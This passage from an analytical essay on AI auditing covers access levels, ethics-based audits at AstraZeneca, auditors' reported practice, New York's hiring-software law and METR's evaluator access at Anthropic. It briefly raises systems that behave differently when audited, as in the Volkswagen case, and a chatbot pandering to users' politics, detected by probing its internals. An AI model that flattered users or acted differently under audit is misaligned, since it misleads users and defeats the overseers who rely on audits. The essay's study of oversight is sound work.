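If the bank never collected the labels, the auditor could guess them from names or postcodes, but wrong guesses would hide part of the gap. Suppose the bank approved 60 of 100 applicants from A and 30 of 100 from B, and the auditor mislabels a fifth of each group as the other, regardless of the bank's decision. The people labelled A then include 80 from A, of whom the bank approved 48, and 20 from B, of whom it approved 6. The auditor calculates approval rates of 54% for A and 36% for B, a gap of 18 percentage points when the true gap is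 30.

Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access and describe what each allows:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Run test cases and search for inputs that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Use this information to guide the search |
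| De facto white-box | Indirect use of the model's internal workings, with no ability to copy its parameters | Apply white-box methods remotely |
| White-box | Full access to the model | Study its internal computations, or train it further to reveal dormant capabilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results | Trace problems to the data or to developers' decisions |

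A black-box audit can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that produces it, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that there are no failures. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect answers and look for signs of pandering. With white-box access, they can also test whether a classifier can tell from the model's internal representations if the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If it can't, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way.

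More access to the model would not solve the problem of missing labels. With black-box access, the auditor could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in postcode. This would show how the model treats them, but not how many real members of each group the bank approved. The model's parameters don't contain that number either. The auditor needs the bank's records, which are outside-the-box information, and the records must include the labels.

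*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access provides concrete evidence about the particular system, works whatever the system's internal design, and avoids some of the risks of stronger access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since a minimum need not be sufficient. However, the paper also describes the results of black-box audits as guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That claim is too strong because, as the Volkswagen case shows, it holds only if the system treats the auditor's queries like any others.

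Developers may object that deeper access could lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work either remotely, through an interface that keeps the parameters on the developer's servers, or on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing would add legal protection. They think these measures could reduce the risk to roughly what the developer's own employees pose, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure enough. They also expect developers to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it.

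### Global systems under national law

A bank may train its model in one country, run it on servers in a second and lend in a third. An auditor with legal powers in one country may have no right to inspect records in the others. Mökander and colleagues want countries to harmonise their rules, but they see a dilemma. A lack of shared ethical standards may lead to protectionism and nationalism, while differences in policy may cause a race to the bottom, in which companies settle where taxes are lowest and they have the most freedom to experiment.

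Both dangers come from a failure to harmonise, so they are better seen as two reasons to harmonise than as a dilemma. Harmonisation conflicts more seriously with one of the advantages that Mökander and colleagues claim for EBA, its ability to adapt to local norms. Much of this flexibility would disappear if every country required the same definition of fairness, but if each required its own, passing an audit in one country would mean little in another.

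Countries could reduce the problem by harmonising only the audit procedure, such as report formats and auditors' access rights. They could also apply their rules based on where the borrower lives, since a bank can move its developers abroad more easily than its customers. Neither measure would settle which standards to use, and the second would not stop a company from developing and testing a risky system in a permissive country before selling it elsewhere.

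### Authorised agencies and voluntary audits

Mökander and colleagues mainly propose, as Mökander and Floridi had already done in February, that regulators authorise independent agencies to conduct the audits but keep the ultimate power to impose sanctions. The aim is to encourage private audit schemes without transferring power and final responsibility from the courts to private actors. For example, an authorised agency might examine the bank's software and report a breach, and the regulator would decide on the penalty.

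This doesn't obviously fit their definition of EBA as a "soft yet formal" mechanism for conduct beyond what the law requires. "Formal" means only that the organisation officially states, documents and communicates the mechanism, not that it is compulsory. They also write about voluntary procedures that regulators can support, but later discuss how to mandate EBA.

These statements are consistent if the law makes the audit compulsory and leaves the choice of values to the bank. If the regulator punishes the bank for failing to meet standards that the bank set itself, the bank will set low ones. If it punishes the bank for failing to meet the regulator's standards, those standards are law and the audit is no longer post-compliance. The regulator could instead punish only false statements, failures to keep records and refusals of access. The bank could then adopt a modest definition of fairness,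 but could not claim that it applied a more demanding one.

This is the most coherent reading, but it gives regulators a much smaller role than "supreme sanctioning power" suggests. A bank that honestly reported harmful but legal lending would face no penalty except bad publicity. Mökander and colleagues leave room for stricter rules alongside EBA. Under the EU's draft AI Act of 2021, high-risk systems would have to undergo assessments, and Mökander and colleagues saw EBA as a way for providers to demonstrate values beyond the legal minimum.

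In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a study of the algorithmic auditing field, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini recommended that the law require independent audits against clearly defined standards, along with disclosure of the main findings. They also recommended that auditors involve the people most likely to be harmed, and that auditors be formally evaluated and possibly accredited.

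There is considerable overlap here, since authorising agencies is a form of accreditation and Mökander and colleagues also want to give different stakeholders a voice. The conflict is over standards and disclosure, which EBA leaves largely to the organisation. The July paper, published a year earlier, contains two possible defences. The first, that full transparency could expose private data or trade secrets, is weak against a demand for the main findings, since approval rates for large groups don't reveal any individual's income. The second, that principles have to fit the local context, is stronger because no single definition of fairness suits every use, but a regulator could set different standards for lending and for medicine.

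Authorisation also does not determine who chooses and pays the auditor. If the bank can choose among ten authorised agencies, they still compete for its business, and the lenient ones may win it. A regulator could instead assign the agencies and pay them from a levy on loan applications. The bank's and the small lender's audits cost £50,000 each, and a levy of about 20p per application would cover both. The small lender's bill would fall to about £400, but the bank's would nearly double, so the bank would be unlikely to join voluntarily.

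## What audits from 2021 to 2026 showed about the constraints

When the July paper appeared, few researchers had watched a company go through an ethics-based audit, but Mökander and Floridi were already doing so. Their 2022 paper, *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, describes 12 months of observation at AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with more than 76,000 employees. The two researchers joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, some of them several times.

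AstraZeneca's audit, in the last quarter of 2021, closely fitted the July paper's definition of EBA. It assessed the company against principles that its board had published a year earlier, which require AI to be fair, explainable and accountable, among other things. The auditor was an outside professional services firm, which the researchers cannot name because of a non-disclosure agreement. The firm reviewed the company's overall governance, looked at selected projects in depth and reported to internal decision-makers.

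For 14 weeks the auditors interviewed staff and read sample documents. They asked open questions instead of using a checklist, and Mökander and Floridi thought the best moments came when auditors and in-house experts debated how to measure a model's properties. This was a dialectic audit in the July paper's sense. The auditors did not examine any source code, datasets or model outputs, which surprised some of the staff, including one who said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

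Mökander and Floridi reply that a process audit needs less access to proprietary material and can improve systems that the company has yet to build. They concede that it can't verify claims about the effects of self-learning systems over time. The audit also left most of the technical constraints untested, since opacity, for example, doesn't hinder an auditor who never inspects a model.

### What counted as AI at AstraZeneca

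The company first had to decide which systems its principles covered. Internal auditors feared a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used for years. One manager said the team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistics.

AstraZeneca settled on a list of examples to show which systems were in scope. An automated test that helps assign patients to different arms of a clinical trial was in scope, but a statistical test that a researcher runs while analysing data was not. The company then classed each system in scope as low, medium or high risk. A developer can apply such a list to a particular project but can't use it to work out how many systems the company has. AstraZeneca had no full inventory, so the auditors depended on the business to choose the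 projects for in-depth review.

Who selects the systems for an audit can affect whether it finds serious faults. Suppose a company has 40 systems, three of them with serious faults. An auditor who picks five at random has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one faulty system. If managers pick the five, the chance may be zero, and the auditor can't tell whether they chose their best systems. Mökander and Floridi don't report that anyone at AstraZeneca chose systems in this way.

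The July paper warned that owners might withhold information, but AstraZeneca itself lacked the information, a problem that none of the sixteen constraints quite covers. The paper's broad definition of an automated decision-making system would make a full inventory even harder to compile.

### Different standards and unseen data

AstraZeneca's business areas operate independently. Research and development has a central data office and builds many of its own systems, while the commercial side mostly uses analytics software to support other work. Research staff tended to think of risks to patients, and commercial staff of financial or contractual risks, so the two groups may mean different things when they call a system "low risk". The July paper had described conflicting standards as a problem between countries, but at AstraZeneca the problem arose within one company.

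The researchers' advice on what to standardise across a company is not entirely consistent. Mökander and Floridi would use the same procedures everywhere to check compliance with laws and regulations, and adapt the more open-ended questions about risk to each business area. In the companion paper *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022) point out that laws differ between countries, so a multinational can't always apply the same compliance checks everywhere. They would harmonise the risk audits instead, because these let local managers justify their own choices. An auditor could ask every area the same questions and accept different answers, but would still need a common scale to decide which answers were worrying.

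Suppliers caused a problem that was harder to solve. Under AstraZeneca's rules, training data should be robust and inclusive, so the auditors asked how staff had collected and processed it. Neither the auditors nor the company could see all the data used to train systems bought from outside. One participant had tried to get it from an external partner and failed.

The July paper had treated cooperation as an alternative to legal compulsion. AstraZeneca cooperated, but this was not enough because the supplier had not committed to doing the same. Mökander and Floridi suggest adding ethical criteria to procurement and to contracts with research partners. A company of AstraZeneca's size can probably insist on such criteria, but a small lender buying a standard credit-scoring product has much less bargaining power. Mökander and Floridi also warn that if in-house systems face stricter requirements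 than purchased ones, managers may outsource the risky projects.

### What the audit cost and what it changed

AstraZeneca's employees spent about 2,000 hours on the audit, on top of the auditor's fee. That is roughly 140 hours a week, or three to four people working full-time. About four other full-time staff had been putting AI governance into practice across the company since 2020.

For AstraZeneca this is a tiny expense, but in a company of 50 people, 2,000 hours would be more than 2% of the staff's total working time for a year. A small company would have fewer systems to review, but it would still have to agree on principles, train staff and find documents, so the figures support the concern in the July paper about smaller organisations. The figures also come from what Mökander and Floridi call a relatively light-touch audit, and the combination of functionality, code and impact audits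 that the July paper recommends would presumably cost more.

Mökander and Floridi nevertheless conclude that businesses have clear incentives to run such audits. They cite an estimate that a software bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix in testing than in design, but this is weak support because AstraZeneca's auditors did not test any software for bugs. The better evidence is that the approaching audit led managers to discuss the principles with their teams and encouraged business areas to set up ways to show that they followed them. But progress was slow. The company took over six months to write the principles and another year to embed them, and people in some parts of it had still not heard of the compliance document by the time of the audit.

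It is unknown whether any of this made an AI system fairer or safer. Mökander and Floridi say they described the difficulties of auditing and did not measure how it affected the behaviour of AI systems. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which the University of Oxford administered, and employed three of the companion paper's five authors. Both papers disclose these ties. Mökander and Floridi acknowledge that such funding can create pressure to produce findings the company wants to hear, and say they set clear boundaries and checked employees' accounts against other sources.

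The unflattering findings, such as the missing inventory and the unseen data, are therefore easier to trust than the optimistic conclusion about incentives. They probably apply elsewhere too, because pharmaceutical companies have long experience with sensitive data and strict regulation, and a company without that experience would probably find an audit harder.

### What auditors reported in 2022

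*The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) draws on interviews conducted between April and August 2022 with 34 auditors at 23 organisations in seven countries. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and five had internal auditors.

Most of the auditors said that regulation drove companies to commission audits, and they most often mentioned the EU's AI Act, which was not yet law. Reputation came second. One auditor complained that companies talked about AI ethics without giving it a budget, and blamed the lack of well-defined regulation. This fits the concern in the July paper that competition discourages voluntary audits.

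The audits concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, for which technical tests exist. But auditors had no agreed way to measure even bias, so the philosophical disagreement about fairness was also a practical obstacle. One auditor had planned to define fairness, measure it and sort models into fair and unfair ones, but said, "After I did some reading, I abandoned this idea."

The audits best met two of the July paper's seven criteria, being dialectic and driving re-design. Auditors worked closely with their clients. One auditor described removing 20 input variables from a model and adjusting its settings, which greatly reduced the gap between groups. Some auditors built models for their clients, who then decided which version to use.

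This closeness raised doubts about the auditors' independence. Many of them said they might not be doing "true" auditing, and outside auditors often hoped for further work from the same client. The conflict between collaboration and independence was a theoretical objection in 2021, but a year later practitioners were describing it in their own work.

The audits were much less holistic. Auditors spoke mainly to data scientists, risk managers and executives, and sought out members of the public in only a few cases. If the bank in the earlier examples had its lending audited this way, nobody would speak to a refused applicant. Traceability was poor because many clients couldn't say where their data were or who had made a particular trade-off. As for accountability, almost all the reports were for internal readers, and the auditors had no control over whether a client published anything.

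Some clients monitored their systems continuously, with dashboards that flagged changes in a model's performance or in its treatment of different groups. But one auditor found that several audited systems had gone out of use before their next audit, and that the previous year's metrics no longer suited the rest. This is good evidence for the July paper's point that software can change faster than auditors can assess it.

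Few auditors had a clear measure of success. Some counted a finished report or a cultural change at the client as success, and others had never considered the question. Schiff and colleagues can't establish whether the audits worked, because they relied on auditors' accounts of their own work. All 34 auditors also came from the private sector, so the results provide little evidence about audits by journalists or campaign groups, which have more reason to publish.

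### New York's law on hiring software

Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, classifies audits by what they compare a system with. Technical audits use specifications, for instance for accuracy or safety. Legal audits use laws and regulations, and ethics-based audits use voluntary principles. These types overlap, because a legal auditor often needs technical tests to gather evidence.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of hiring software, but these are mainly legal audits, so they test the sixteen constraints only by analogy. Employers there don't choose their own baseline, so a failure may come from the wording of the statute rather than a weakness of EBA. The auditors still face similar problems of access, independence and missing data. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were still a proposal when the paper appeared in July 2021, now start in December 2027 and August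 2028, so Europe can't yet offer a comparable test on a larger scale.

The city began enforcing its law on 5 July 2023, as CIO Dive reported. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets out the main duties. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates or assess staff for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify the people the tool will assess. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and uses these rates to calculate impact ratios. If a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 45/60, or 0.75.

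A ratio of 1 for every group amounts to demographic parity, so the city had fixed the measure of fairness by law. This makes audits easier to compare, but the ratio doesn't show whether the tool rejected people who could have done the job. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, points out that the audits measure only one type of bias, and only for race and gender. A tool could screen out older applicants without affecting the published figures.

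The law also has a scope problem much like AstraZeneca's. It applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgement. If an employer ranks applicants 45% by a tool's score and 55% by a written test, the law seems not to require an audit. Employers have broad discretion to decide whether the law covers them, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, and some deny that their tools meet the definition. Many also keep no record of applicants' race and gender, so auditors lack the data they need to calculate the ratios, an obstacle predicted almost exactly in the July paper.

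Few audits have become public. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study that found 14 audit reports among 267 employers. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected all 44 public reports they knew of by early November 2024 and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An employer with no public report may use no AI hiring tool, consider its tool exempt or be breaking the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools, even without enforcement.

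Published audits probably show less bias than the full set of audits would. Most of the audits in the study that Consumer Reports describes showed no bias by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's rule of thumb. The researchers suspected that employers posted favourable audits and withheld the rest, because an unfavourable one could attract a discrimination lawsuit. Lawyers might reasonably advise a client that breaking Local Law 144 was the smaller risk. The July paper warned that companies might trick their auditors, but employers have no need to do so if they can withhold unfavourable audits.

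### Who checked the regulator

The July paper expressed the hope that a regulator could oversee both companies and auditors. New York had one, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. In December 2025, the State Comptroller's office published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases.

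These are potential violations, and several may concern the same company. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say the potential violations involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. They also say the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit. The comparison therefore shows how carefully the department read the audits it had, but doesn't cover employers that published none.

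The department relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department also made little use of its own investigation procedures or of the city's technology office, which could have supplied expertise.

In reply, the department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why it received so few complaints, look for violations nobody had complained about, or fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had identified. Without that work, it can't know whether non-compliance is widespread.

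The city has a similar gap in its knowledge of its own software. City & State (2026) reported in August that the Comptroller had published a report criticising the city for relying on agencies to declare which AI tools they use. Legal authority evidently achieves little without staff, expertise and a list of what to inspect, although the July paper treated it as the main remedy for the institutional constraints it described.

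### Evaluators inside an AI company

In these cases, outsiders got the most extensive access through a voluntary agreement. In October, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR publishes its results and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can, however, require redactions.

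This case, too, tests the constraints only by analogy. In November, METR's first report under these terms to raise the issue sharply assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In Mökander's scheme, this assessment is closer to a technical audit than to a check against ethical principles. But like EBA, it depended on the company's consent, and METR's access resembled the privileged access that the July paper had proposed for sensitive material.

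Anthropic says that some information about its safety work is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it shows this information to evaluators and lets them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Many of the auditors in the 2022 interviews could not have met this standard. However, evaluators who work in a company's offices on its equipment still depend on it to some extent.

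METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

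METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This tells readers more than an ordinary confidential audit would, but they still have to trust METR's judgement, and more so than usual here, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.
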